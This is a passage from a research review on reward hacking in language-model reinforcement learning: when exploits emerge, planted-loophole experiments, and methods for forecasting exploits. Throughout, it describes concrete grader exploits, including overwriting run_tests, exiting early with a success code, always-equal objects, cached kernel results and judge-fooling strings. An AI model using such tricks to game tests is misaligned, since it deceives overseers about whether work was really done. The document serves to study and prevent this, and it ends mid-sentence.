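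In one traffic task, the reward was the average speed of the cars, although the aim was short journeys. Agents with small neural networks let a car merge from a side road, which slightly slowed traffic on the main road. Agents with larger networks stopped the car before it could merge, so traffic on the main road moved faster, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

These abrupt shifts occurred between networks of different sizes, not between stages of one training run. Pan and colleagues varied training length only in the Atari game, where the intended reward at first rose along with the flawed one, then fell as training continued. This result supports the idea that exploitation can come late, but it comes from one environment and does not show a sudden change.

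In the same study, Pan and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the flawed and intended rewards over 30 rollouts in each setting, using one agent from the first 1 percent of training and one fully trained agent. The correlation was lower for the trained agent, though usually still high. Agreement between a grader and the intended goal depends on which situations the policy visits, so a grader that looks sound when audited on early rollouts may be less reliable on later ones.

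*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) studied a related question in language models. The experimenters trained a model on a sequence of increasingly serious opportunities to game its reward, beginning with flattery of users' political views. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward, and it occasionally did so without any training on that task. The experimenters put the model directly into this final situation, so the earlier training must have raised a and not r. Practice at one exploit can make a policy more likely to use another, even if it has learned no new skill that the second exploit requires.

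### Late situations in language-model environments

The simplest situation that appears late in training is the end of a long rollout. In the run described in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), rollouts averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, and total token counts on the test tasks generally grew as the policy improved. An auditor who samples the starting policy, or sets a lower length limit to save money, will see the ends of fewer long rollouts than training will produce.

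Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven, in which each task needed the output of the one before it. The grader recomputed earlier outputs to reject forged ones. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped to an average of 8.1 percent at five, and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to hidden checks, because the fifth task was the first whose result a model could not verify for itself. A model that fails at the third task never reaches that point. Thaman tested finished models, each on five chains of every length, and did not follow any policy through training.

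A policy can exploit other flaws only after it has done part of the task correctly, even if the rollout is short. For example, graders for kernels, which are programs that run on graphics chips, typically check that the output is right and then measure speed. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, describes agents whose kernels computed the right answer during the correctness check, stored it, and returned the stored copy during the timed runs. A policy must be able to write a correct kernel before it can use this exploit.

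The agent trained in *CUDA-L1* (2025) also learned to write kernels that stored results and looked them up by the memory address of the input. *Kevin* (2025), which also trained a model to write kernels, identified a flaw that required less skill to exploit. The grader ran a reference program immediately before the tested kernel, and the kernel could receive the block of memory that still held the reference program's output. A kernel that compiled and ran but computed only part of the answer would then pass, because the rest was already there. These cases show that an exploit can require skill at the intended task, but not that it appeared late in a run. The CUDA-L1 team noticed the stored results during initial training, and a capable starting model may reach such a situation almost immediately.

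The results file in the build example has the same precondition, since it exists only once the program compiles. Files that the environment's makers leave behind don't have this precondition. On one task in *Maco-RL* (2026), the model copied a ready-made implementation from a build folder that was available from the start of the rollout, so even an unskilled policy could have found it by chance. A later section covers this kind of leak.

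A policy can also create the situation itself by editing a test, altering an installed package or leaving a process running, and it may benefit later if the grader works in the same workspace. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a defence in which the system extracts only the policy's code changes, applies them to a fresh copy of the project and runs its own tests there. Without that defence, an early edit may earn nothing until the policy can also do the rest of the job. For example, an altered test earns no reward if the program crashes before any test runs. Sampled rollouts may then contain the edit but no reward, so an auditor who reads only rewarded rollouts will miss it.

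Some of these situations begin with a mistake by the policy. *Tmax* (2026) describes a rollout in which a 9-billion-parameter model, after reinforcement learning, accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to read. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the requested table of invoices by hand. The grader gave this rollout zero. A more lenient grader could have rewarded it, and someone who had checked that grader only with the documents in place would not have known this.

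### State that outlasts a rollout or a model's memory

Auditors usually test an environment in its original condition, but during training, changes made in one rollout may remain when the next begins. *BunshinRL* (2026), which describes a system for copying an agent's whole workspace, notes that an action can change files, running processes and the memory of open applications. Restoring only the files leaves the other changes in place, and restoring the whole workspace does not undo what the agent did to an outside service.

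In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), fully resetting a phone takes several minutes, so the system only returns to the home screen after each episode. Files and clipboard contents may carry over, and a rollout that finds a finished document saved by an earlier one can collect reward for work it did not do. A short audit may miss this because the first rollout has no earlier changes to exploit, and too few may accumulate afterward to matter. The developers add periodic full resets because accumulated changes could make some tasks trivial, but they present these as a precaution, not as a response to an exploit they had seen.

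Long rollouts create a similar problem within a single attempt, because they can exceed the model's context window. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the policy then writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. The summary receives the rollout's final reward, so training affects what the policy includes. *RECAP* (2026) adds that a long task may involve several summaries, and that the final reward is a noisy measure of any one summary's value.

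A policy that summarizes its earlier work during a long rollout could develop exploits that no short rollout would contain. It might leave out an instruction not to change the tests, or record an unchecked result as checked, and then rely on that summary for the rest of the rollout. If the grader accepts the outcome, training reinforces the misleading summary along with the policy's other actions.

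In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), the workspace also stays in place when the system replaces the policy's context, so the policy could find a file that it altered earlier and treat it as original. An audit whose rollouts all fit within the context limit does not test any of this. But no published training run appears to have produced a grader exploit that depends on a summary, so the danger is still hypothetical.

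### Evidence from language models in training

Experiments with language models show that an exploit can become dominant late in training even if models attempted it from the start. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models write access to the function that tested their solutions to programming problems. From the first training step, both models tried to rewrite this function in a large share of rollouts. Most of these attempts failed because the models wrote new tests that their own solutions could not pass. After about ten steps, the models mostly tried to solve the problems legitimately. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the function, but now replaced the tests with print statements that could not fail, and this soon became the dominant behavior. The pattern appeared in all five repetitions with each model.

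Wu and Tang deliberately gave the models access, so the situation was within reach throughout. The models were inclined to use that access from the start, but they did not at first have a version of the exploit that the grader would accept. If all rewriting counts as one exploit, f was low at first and then rose. If the print statements count as a separate exploit, its f was always high and its a was initially low. Either way, an auditor would have found a clear warning in the failed rollouts at step 0, but little by looking only for successful cheating.

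The same experiments support the idea that models are most likely to exploit tasks where their honest progress stalls. When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, the more capable of the two models kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests, but the weaker model, which solved fewer problems, did go back.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, reports evidence from a larger training effort that is harder to interpret. It distinguishes leaks already in the environment from shortcuts that depend on how the policy looks for information. Before training on software-repair tasks, the team removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access where a task did not need it. Tampering with the grading code then no longer helped, and rollouts that did so passed 41 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all rollouts.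 But rollouts in which the policy retrieved an existing solution passed 72 percent of the time, although they made up only about 4 percent of the total.

The team then compared training with and without a monitor that penalised known shortcuts. Without the monitor, the share of attempts that passed without using a known shortcut fell sharply late in training, even though the ordinary pass rate could stay high. The team kept adding shortcuts to the monitor's list as it observed them during training, because a better policy may find ones that the initial review missed.

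This is evidence of late reward hacking, but the policy may not have needed training to reach the situation it exploited. A policy can search for a published fix in its first few actions, long before it has the skill to write one. The sharp fall could therefore reflect a growing preference for searching, as in the previous section's account of rare behaviour, without any change in which situations the policy could reach.

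To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how often rollouts reach a flaw, and how often those that reach it exploit it, at several points in the same run. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) places hidden answers and faulty code in a simulated file system and automatically records when an agent reads or uses them. If researchers also recorded which rollouts got far enough to find the planted material, they could estimate r separately from a. No published training run of a language model appears to report both as training proceeds, so the size of the arrival effect in practice remains unknown.

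## Experiments with planted loopholes

In an ordinary training run, developers do not know in advance which flaws the policy will exploit, so they can rarely reconstruct how an exploit grew from its first appearance. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a flaw themselves and recording how often the policy uses it at each training step. These experiments test the growth laws on real models, although mostly on small ones and over a few hundred steps.

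### A hidden reward for one word

Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted reinforcement learning, ran the simplest experiment of this kind in May 2026. It asked Meta's small model Llama 3.2 1B to write a story about an ancient forest, and gave extra reward to any story that contained a particular word, which the prompt did not mention. The company used a separate run for each word, with 100 training steps and 128 rollouts per step. The hidden bonus stands in for a grader flaw because it rewards something unrelated to the task. A program can count the word, so there is no dispute over what counts as an exploit.

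The table shows how often the starting model used each word and how many steps passed before half of the stories contained it. The last three columns give the number of steps each of the three growth laws predicts when scaled to match the 18 steps that "midnight" took.

| Word | Share before training | Steps to 50% | Plain policy gradient | GRPO with very large groups | Steady movement of the logit |
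|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – | – | – |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 56 | 33 | 23 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 83 | 41 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 165 | 58 | 28 |

The steady law, under which rarity hardly matters, correctly predicts the time for "forgotten", but the three rarest words took about two to four times as long as it predicts. Plain policy gradient, under which a word ten times rarer takes ten times as long, predicts times that are too long for all three. The observed times lie between the predictions for plain policy gradient and those for GRPO with very large groups, as expected for groups of ordinary size.

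Prime Intellect concluded that above 1 percent, each doubling of the starting share saves about three to five steps. It also concluded that the relationship flattens below 1 percent, but its figures suggest that it steepens instead. Halving the starting share adds about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", but about 25 between "midnight" and "Tuesday". The relationship looks flat only for "ocean" and "copper". Prime Intellect's explanation, that an early search phase takes up most of the time when a word is rare, also fits a steepening curve better than a flattening one.

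The starting shares are uncertain. All six match whole numbers of stories out of 640 (535, 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1), so Prime Intellect probably sampled 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one of them. A single sighting is compatible with any true share from about 0.004 to 0.87 percent, so the order of the three rarest words is unreliable. However, sampling error cannot reconcile the steady law with the data. At the pace of "midnight", a word that needs 100 steps would have to start at a share of about one in 10 billion, and it would then almost certainly not have appeared in 640 stories. Under plain policy gradient, a starting share of about 0.26 percent would explain the same delay.

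Besides being rare, "Tuesday" may have been slow to learn because it required changes to the rest of the story. When training rewarded it, nine other words that Prime Intellect was tracking shifted by more than five percentage points, because the policy had to write a different kind of story to fit in a day of the week. Training on "copper" changed almost nothing else, since a forest story can easily contain a copper key. A real exploit may likewise need changes in the rest of the rollout before it works, and its starting frequency does not reflect how large those changes are.

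Prime Intellect also concluded more broadly that an exploit's rarity only delays its emergence and never prevents it. The experiment supports this for exploits that initially appear in as few as about one in 640 rollouts. At that rate, the policy produces the word about once every five steps from the beginning, so training has regular opportunities to reinforce it. An exploit that starts at one in 100,000 would have only a 12 percent chance of appearing in the 12,800 rollouts of such a run.

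### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

In another set of runs, Prime Intellect kept "silver" as the hidden word and changed how it scored the visible task. The prompts asked for short texts, for example on the benefits of exercise, that met up to nine formal requirements, such as exactly five sentences, no commas and only lowercase letters. The total reward was a weighted sum of the score on these requirements and the hidden reward.

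| How the visible task was scored | Visible score during training | Steps until half of the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements must be met | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one requirement is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

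The exploit spread fastest when the visible task gave the policy nothing to learn. The hidden word alone determines the advantages when every rollout in a group gets the same task score, and it has less influence when those scores vary.

The earlier argument that an exploit gets no advantage on a prompt that the policy always solves honestly holds when the grader gives 1 or 0, because an exploit can then at best equal an honest success. In this experiment, however, "silver" earned reward on top of a finished task, so a perfect text with the word always beat a perfect text without it. Easy tasks therefore protect against exploits that replace the work, but not against those that earn a bonus, such as adding a phrase that raises a judge's score.

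Prime Intellect gives only one onset for each condition, so a gap as small as 47 versus 51 may not be meaningful. The same caution applies to two failed attempts at prevention. One added a rule against words containing the letter v, which excludes "silver" but also many ordinary words. The rule therefore kept the visible score down, and the exploit spread further. The other told the policy not to write about metals, and onset came at step 41 instead of step 64. A 3-billion-parameter model also hacked sooner with this instruction, at step 53 instead of step 66.

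Once "silver" began to rise, it went from near zero to about half of all texts in roughly 20 steps. A developer who read rollouts every 50 steps could see almost no cases of the exploit at one inspection and find it dominant at the next.

### Overwriting the tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, planted a flaw that a programmer could easily introduce by accident. Their policy, Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-4B, wrote Python solutions to medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt mentioned that the grader would call a function named run_tests, but did not say that the policy could overwrite it. If the policy's answer defined a function with that name, the new function replaced the grader's and the real tests never ran. A wrong solution that passed the policy's own tests then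 earned the same reward of 3.0 as a correct one. Any code that compiled earned another 0.5.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the same team found that the untrained policy overwrote the tests, or tried to, in 0.09 percent of its answers. Each training step used 16 rollouts on each of 16 prompts, so at that rate an attempt would occur about once every four or five steps. An audit of 500 rollouts would have a 64 percent chance of containing no attempts, and an audit of 4,000 about a 3 percent chance. The runs lasted 200 steps, and the exploit became dominant after roughly 80 to 100.

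Some of the policy's test functions returned immediately without testing anything. Others printed the results without comparing them with the right answers, and some checked only the simple examples in the problem statement.

For the later study, Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps and ran each condition ten times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the problems. They counted a run as hacked if rollouts that used the exploit came to outnumber correct ones. The starting policy solved about 20 percent of the standard set of problems and 49 percent of an easier set of the same size. All ten runs on the standard set were counted as hacked, compared with six of ten on the easier set. The hacking also began about 70 steps later on average with the easier problems.

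The four runs that did not hack are relevant to Prime Intellect's view that rare exploits are merely slow to appear. Wong and colleagues continued all ten runs on the easier problems to 800 steps, and the final hacking rates barely changed for any seed. This fits the account in which honest solutions crowd out a rare exploit until the policy no longer samples it. Some of the stability may instead come from the learning rate, which their standard schedule lowers during a run.

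One clean pilot run is therefore weak evidence that an environment has no loophole. On the easier problems, a single pilot would have had a 40 percent chance of showing no takeover, although every problem contained the flaw. Two pilots would both have come out clean about 16 percent of the time. Deng and colleagues, whose 325 runs included the same loophole, also found that onset differed between repeated runs of the same training recipe.

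Discovering an exploit and reinforcing it can also take different amounts of time. When Wong and colleagues gave partial credit for each test passed, the first exploits appeared no later than they did without it. But the exploits' average advantage was lower, because wrong answers also earned some reward, and more steps passed between the first exploit and the point where exploits became dominant. The overall delay was small and not statistically significant.

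Switching to easier problems changes more than the supply of honest reward, so it cannot isolate the effect of that supply. Wu and Tang ran a more controlled test with their two models, which could also rewrite the grader's tests. They kept the problems the same and limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. Both models settled on successful test rewriting sooner when the limit was lower, including the one that had stayed honest on these problems without a limit. Scarce honest reward can therefore lead to reward hacking even when the problems, the flaw and the model's abilities stay the same.

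### What the policy already knows

Whether a policy finds an exploit may depend on whether it has encountered that exploit before. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic game in which the policy must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The policy can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that checks the answer, so it can cheat by changing the target to a number it can reach or by making the checker approve everything. Because arithmetic is easy to verify, the researchers always knew whether the policy had really solved the problem.

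Of eight models trained directly on this task, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the game, although the loophole was available to all eight.

Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on worked examples from a stronger model. Khalifa and colleagues used examples from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept only those whose answers passed the checker, a common way to remove bad examples. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, and those answers passed too. Fewer than 200 of the 15,599 remaining examples, about 1.2 percent, were cheats.

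After this preparation, the models still almost never cheated. Once reinforcement learning began, several started exploiting the checker within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent during training and over 96 percent in the final test, though neither had learned to cheat without the examples. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models remained below 20 percent.

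To check that the cheating examples caused the hacking, and not fine-tuning in general, the team removed them and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking stayed near zero throughout the run, and the policy solved about 78 percent of the problems without cheating. Further experiments with small models varied the share of cheating examples in a set fixed at 2,000 examples. At 5 percent, hacking began later than at 10 or 20 percent.

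The examples also influenced which exploit the policy chose. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B nearly always disabled the checker, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered cheating without any examples, changed the target. An auditor could have predicted the 7B model's behavior by comparing the fine-tuning examples with the correct arithmetic. Sampling the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning would have been less informative, since it rarely cheated at that stage.

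Text that merely describes an exploit can have a similar effect. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about several ways to fool a grader, either in the prompt or through documents used in earlier training. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments. Their main finding was that models that learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated situations, but how the models came to hack is more relevant to late exploits.

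Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the design at the UK AI Security Institute with models whose weights are public. They wrote about 70,000 artificial documents, such as blog posts and research papers, that described three exploits:

- ending the test program early with a code that signals success
- returning an object that counts as equal to anything
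- adding a configuration file that turns failed tests into passes

The researchers trained four models on the documents, then on ordinary instructions where needed, and finally by reinforcement learning on programming problems whose grader was vulnerable to all three exploits. The reinforcement-learning prompts did not mention hacking. The two Olmo 3 models learned to hack in both of their runs, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B did not learn to in either of theirs.

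The GPT-OSS models could carry out the exploits. Both learned to hack in most runs when Golechha and colleagues described the exploits in the prompt and told the models not to use them. The GPT-OSS models had already completed OpenAI's final stages of training, while the Olmo models started from checkpoints that had not yet gone through their developer's. That training may have made the GPT-OSS models less inclined to act on what they had read.

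Before reinforcement learning, the documents had changed the models' knowledge much more than their behaviour. Asked general questions about reward hacking, the models named one of the three exploits 25 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 7 percent for models that had not read the documents. Yet they very rarely hacked on programming problems without hints. Asking the models what they knew about cheating would therefore have given an auditor a clearer warning than sampling their solutions.

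Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used the same three exploits with four other open models. After reading documents about the test environment, all four learned to hack within 500 steps, although Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so later and less often than the rest. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B mostly ended the test program early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B most often used the configuration file. Llama 3.1 8B hacked here but resisted cheating in Countdown-Code even after seeing examples, so a model's resistance in one environment does not reliably carry over to another.

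These replications show that documents can be enough to make an exploit reachable, but they are weaker evidence that the documents were necessary. Golechha and colleagues switched the flaws off in their comparison runs, so those runs cannot show whether the Olmo models would eventually have found the exploits unaided. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues where agents could copy code from one another, agents that had gone through reinforcement learning without reading the documents passed on almost no exploits, which indirectly suggests that the documents may have been needed. Countdown-Code provides the strongest evidence that prior exposure matters, because the team repeated the same training with and without the cheating examples.

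### A failure to produce reward hacking

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to produce reward hacking and largely failed. Their *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. The exploits ranged from trivial, such as adding a particular comment to the code, to difficult for the best open models of the time. Every problem statement contained hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which the policy could in principle work out the exploit.

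The team mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs let the model try again after feedback on its first attempt. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed grader's rewards and a secure grader's rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Hacking accounted for only part of that gap, because many of the solutions behind it were genuine attempts at the task with bugs that the flawed grader's tests missed.

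EleutherAI suspected that Qwen 3 models do not readily carry a habit of hacking from one programming problem to another, so it fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of them. When it did not, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent.

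Yet Qwen3-4B, from the same family, hacked in all ten of Wong and colleagues' runs on the standard problems. The most obvious difference is that Wong and colleagues used the same loophole in all 992 training problems, so a reward on one problem reinforced behaviour that would work on all the others. If EleutherAI spread its 26 exploits evenly, each would work on about 29 problems. A policy that did not generalise between exploits would have to learn each one separately from a small part of the data. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by varying the number of exploits alone.

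Diversity alone does not prevent hacking. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the experimenters trained GPT-OSS 120B and the larger Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of hackable coding environments, some of which they built to make the exploits as varied as possible, and both models hacked reliably. GPT-OSS 120B had failed to learn hacking from documents in Golechha and colleagues' runs, so the outcome depended on the environment for this model too.

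EleutherAI's result matters for the theory because conditions seemed to favor hacking. The flaws were present, the prompt contained hints, and the models could find many of the exploits when asked. But their propensity to use exploits without being asked rose too slowly to matter within the runs the team could afford. Much longer runs might have ended differently.

### How the choice of flaw limits the evidence

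Researchers who plant a flaw usually want the policy to find it, since otherwise they have nothing to study. Prime Intellect chose its hidden words by trial and error to cover a range of starting frequencies. Golechha and colleagues tried several descriptions of the exploits in the prompt and based their main results on the one that most consistently led to hacking. After its failure with Qwen 3, EleutherAI decided to continue with GPT-OSS because its first priority was to produce hacking reliably. These choices are sensible for studying how hacking develops, but they make the share of planted flaws that policies exploit a poor guide to the share of accidental flaws they would exploit in an ordinary run.

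The planted exploits were also fairly common from the start. Wong and colleagues' loophole had the lowest reliably measured starting frequency in these experiments, 0.09 percent of rollouts, and an audit of a few thousand rollouts would probably have caught it. An exploit a hundred times rarer would appear about once in the 102,400 rollouts of one of their 400-step runs. Experiments of this size cannot show what happens to exploits so rare that only a full-scale training run samples them often enough to reinforce them.

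The starting policy could also reach nearly all of the planted flaws in its first rollout, since it can write "Tuesday" or define a test function without first completing a long stretch of honest work. The experiments therefore test how rare behaviour becomes more frequent, but they barely test flaws that a policy can reach only at the end of a task it cannot finish when training begins.

Finally, researchers can reliably count only the exploits they planted. Hu and colleagues confirmed a hack only if a program detected one of the three planted exploits and the solution failed a stricter grader. Their Qwen models also learned an exploit that was not planted, writing the expected test answers directly into their code, and solutions that did this passed the stricter grader too.

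## Attempts to predict which exploit will emerge and when

The planted-loophole experiments mostly explain an exploit's timing after the fact. A forecast would be more useful, because developers could use it to decide which known flaw to repair first, or when in a run to look hardest for cheating. Researchers have tested four ways of making one. Exposure scores and a simulator called SimHack use measurements made before the run being forecast. Importance sampling and direct questioning use successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

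### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues calculated exposure, the expected number of rewarded instances of an exploit per step when training starts. They multiplied the policy's propensity for the exploit by the judge's false-positive rate and the number of rollouts per step. In one of their runs, the policy answered "{" in 2.46 percent of rollouts before training, and the judge accepted that answer on 69 percent of problems. With 256 rollouts per step, the exposure was about 4.3.

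The team tested exposure on 14 families of answers that fool judging models, such as a bare claim that the answer is correct, a fake system notice, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The policy, Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, hardly ever produced any of these unprompted, so the team fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with exploits. Each exploit made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples, and the team rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy so that every exploit appeared once at each level. Because the percentages were unrelated to which exploits the judges accepted, the team could separate the policy's habits from the judges' flaws.

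The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges. Every ten steps, the team collected 200 test answers. It counted an onset when successful uses of one exploit had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row, which happened in 12 runs. The first exploit to spread was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the one that the judge accepted most often in six, and the one that the policy produced most often in two. In five runs, it was neither the most often accepted nor the most often produced.

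Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting which exploits will spread at all. For a randomly chosen pair of exploits from the 24 runs with the four main judges, one that spread and one that did not, exposure gives the higher rank to the one that spread 97 percent of the time, and the false-positive rate alone does so 94 percent of the time. Testing the judge by itself therefore identifies most of the dangerous flaws, and sampling the policy mainly helps to predict which will be exploited first.

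A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the policy would learn to exploit it. One judge was 98 percent accurate. The model its developers had fine-tuned it from, also used as a judge, was 93 percent accurate. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63 percent of problems, and the other accepted it on 13 percent.

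Exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in these runs, roughly twenty times their share in the Countdown-Code experiment. The team therefore added six runs in which two exploits made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples, and recorded its predictions before training. It chose each pair so that the exploit with the higher exposure would be lower on one of the two factors that make up exposure. In one pair, the policy produced a fake system notice about 1.3 times as often as an unsupported claim of correctness, but the judge accepted the claim three times as often. The claim had the higher exposure and spread first, as predicted. The exploit with the higher exposure also spread first in the other runs.

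Exposure also roughly predicts when the first exploit will emerge. In the main runs, the first onset came near step 280 divided by the exposure, or about step 140 for an exposure of 2 and step 70 for an exposure of 4. This is the inverse relation expected from plain policy gradient. Each forecast had a 90 percent window from about half to nearly twice the predicted step. In all six two-exploit runs, the onset fell inside the window but came early, at 62 to 73 percent of the predicted step.

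### Difficulty, repairs and later takeovers

Exposure counts rewarded exploits but does not measure the size of their advantage, which is larger on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of training runs. The runs in each pair shared a judge and a starting policy, but one used hard problems and the other easy ones. In seven pairs an exploit spread on the hard problems and not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. Some exploits on easy problems stayed rare despite exposures as high as 9.4. When the team replaced the false-positive rate in its score with the expected advantage, the exploit that spread received the higher score in 99 percent of comparisons.

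The team also simulated a fix by rejecting one exploit and repeating the run. In two runs it blocked the exploit that had originally spread first, and in both another exploit took over, only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. In one of the two, the prediction based on exposure was wrong about which exploit would take over. The judge accepted the predicted exploit on 30 percent of problems, but it also accepted 26 percent of the policy's ordinary answers, so the policy gained almost nothing by switching to the exploit.

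Scoring each answer against the rest of its group also explains why a rarer exploit later replaced the first one in three of the two-exploit runs. In two of these, the judge accepted "{" on 69 percent of problems and "Thought process:" on 86 percent, compared with about 22 percent of the policy's answers overall at the start. Both exploits beat that average, so both became more common. The policy produced "{" about four times as often, so "{" was rewarded more often and reached onset at step 40. Once "{" filled most groups, the average acceptance rate approached 69 percent, and only an exploit with a higher rate, such as "Thought process:", could have a positive advantage. "Thought process:" reached onset 10 steps after "{" in one run and 130 steps after it in the other.

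Before training, "Thought process:" had an exposure of 1.2 to 1.5, and no exploit with an exposure below 1.9 had spread in the main runs. An auditor using 1.9 as a cut-off would have dismissed the exploit that eventually dominated. A second exploit emerged in six of the 46 runs, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Starting exposure is therefore the better guide to which exploit emerges first, while the judge's false-positive rate is more useful for predicting which emerges last, provided that the policy still samples that exploit by then.

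### Exploits at their natural frequency

Without the fine-tuning, these exploits were too rare to spread. Lyu and colleagues found 19 instances in 174,760 answers from the original policy, or about one in 9,200. Even if a judge accepted all such answers, their combined exposure would be below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any exploit that spread first. A run of 300 steps would then contain about eight rewarded exploits. In the main runs, each exploit that spread first had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before onset. No run that started from a policy without seeded exploits showed any exploitation within 300 steps.

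These runs do not refute Prime Intellect's claim that rarity only delays an exploit, because they lasted only 300 steps. The fitted timing formula puts onset at about step 11,000, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. No ordinary run with a batch of this size would last that long, and honest solutions might crowd out the exploit before then. Such an exploit is therefore too rare to matter to a developer with a fixed budget, whether or not it would eventually emerge in an endless run.

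The rollout budget matters a great deal, though. At 25,000 rollouts per step, the same natural frequency would produce two or three exploits per step, above the level at which exploits spread in these experiments. Lyu and colleagues never varied the batch size, so it is unknown whether exploits would spread in the larger run. They might not, because an update usually averages over the batch, which gives one exploit among 25,000 rollouts less influence than one among 256.

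### Comparing whole training runs

Exposure compares exploits that compete within a run. Deng and colleagues studied when hacking would come to dominate different runs, and found that policies that hacked more before training did not always reach that point sooner. Some policies with a higher initial rate took substantially longer, while some that hardly hacked at first found the exploit and quickly increased their use of it. The initial rate does not measure how often the policy can earn reward honestly or how much a reward on one prompt changes behaviour on others.

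Deng and colleagues' evidence comes from 325 runs with 19.3 million rollouts, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours. The runs covered 33 recipes, or combinations of starting model, prompt order, learning rate and other settings. The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Most runs used the same overwriting loophole as Wong and colleagues' experiments. In the other 20, the grader also gave full reward to code that passed only the examples printed in the problem. Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which half of all rollouts were hacks, a much later stage than the 5-point rise that Lyu and colleagues used.

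Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to as many as 64 could make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues attribute this to larger groups being more likely to contain a rare hack, which training can then reinforce. A lone success also gets a larger advantage in a larger group. But they measured onset in training steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per prompt generates four times as many rollouts as one with 16, so hacking that starts at an earlier step may not have started after fewer total rollouts.

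Training on easy problems before hard ones, as developers often do, led to earlier hacking in these experiments than many other prompt orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in the run, when the policy has already discovered an exploit and honest successes are too scarce to compete strongly with it. They did not test this explanation separately.

Timing also depends on whether the rewarded flaw tends to accompany good work. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a policy a hidden bonus for one feature of its answers, such as certain words or praise of its own work. Hacking emerged in six of eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. The team then compared how often the feature occurred in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps.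 Where the odds of finding it were about the same in both, hacking began by step 116. In the two settings where the odds were only about half as high in successful answers, it began after step 450. Ordinary training probably makes a feature less frequent if it mostly accompanies failure, and the bonus has to overcome this effect. Six onsets are too few to establish the relation firmly. The team attributed the absence of hacking in the other two settings to the feature's rarity, but did not train for longer to check.

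### How SimHack works

SimHack, the simulator that Deng and colleagues built from their runs, does not train a language model. For every prompt it stores three probabilities, for a correct solution, a hack and anything else. One simulated training step goes as follows:

1. The simulator takes the prompts that the recipe schedules for that step.
2. For each prompt, it draws as many outcomes as the recipe has rollouts, according to the three current probabilities.
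3. It gives each outcome a reward and compares it with the others on the same prompt, as GRPO does.
4. It adjusts the probabilities of all prompts, including those outside the batch.

The last step contains what the simulator has learned. Let Δ be the amount by which training has so far raised the logit for hacking on some prompt. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

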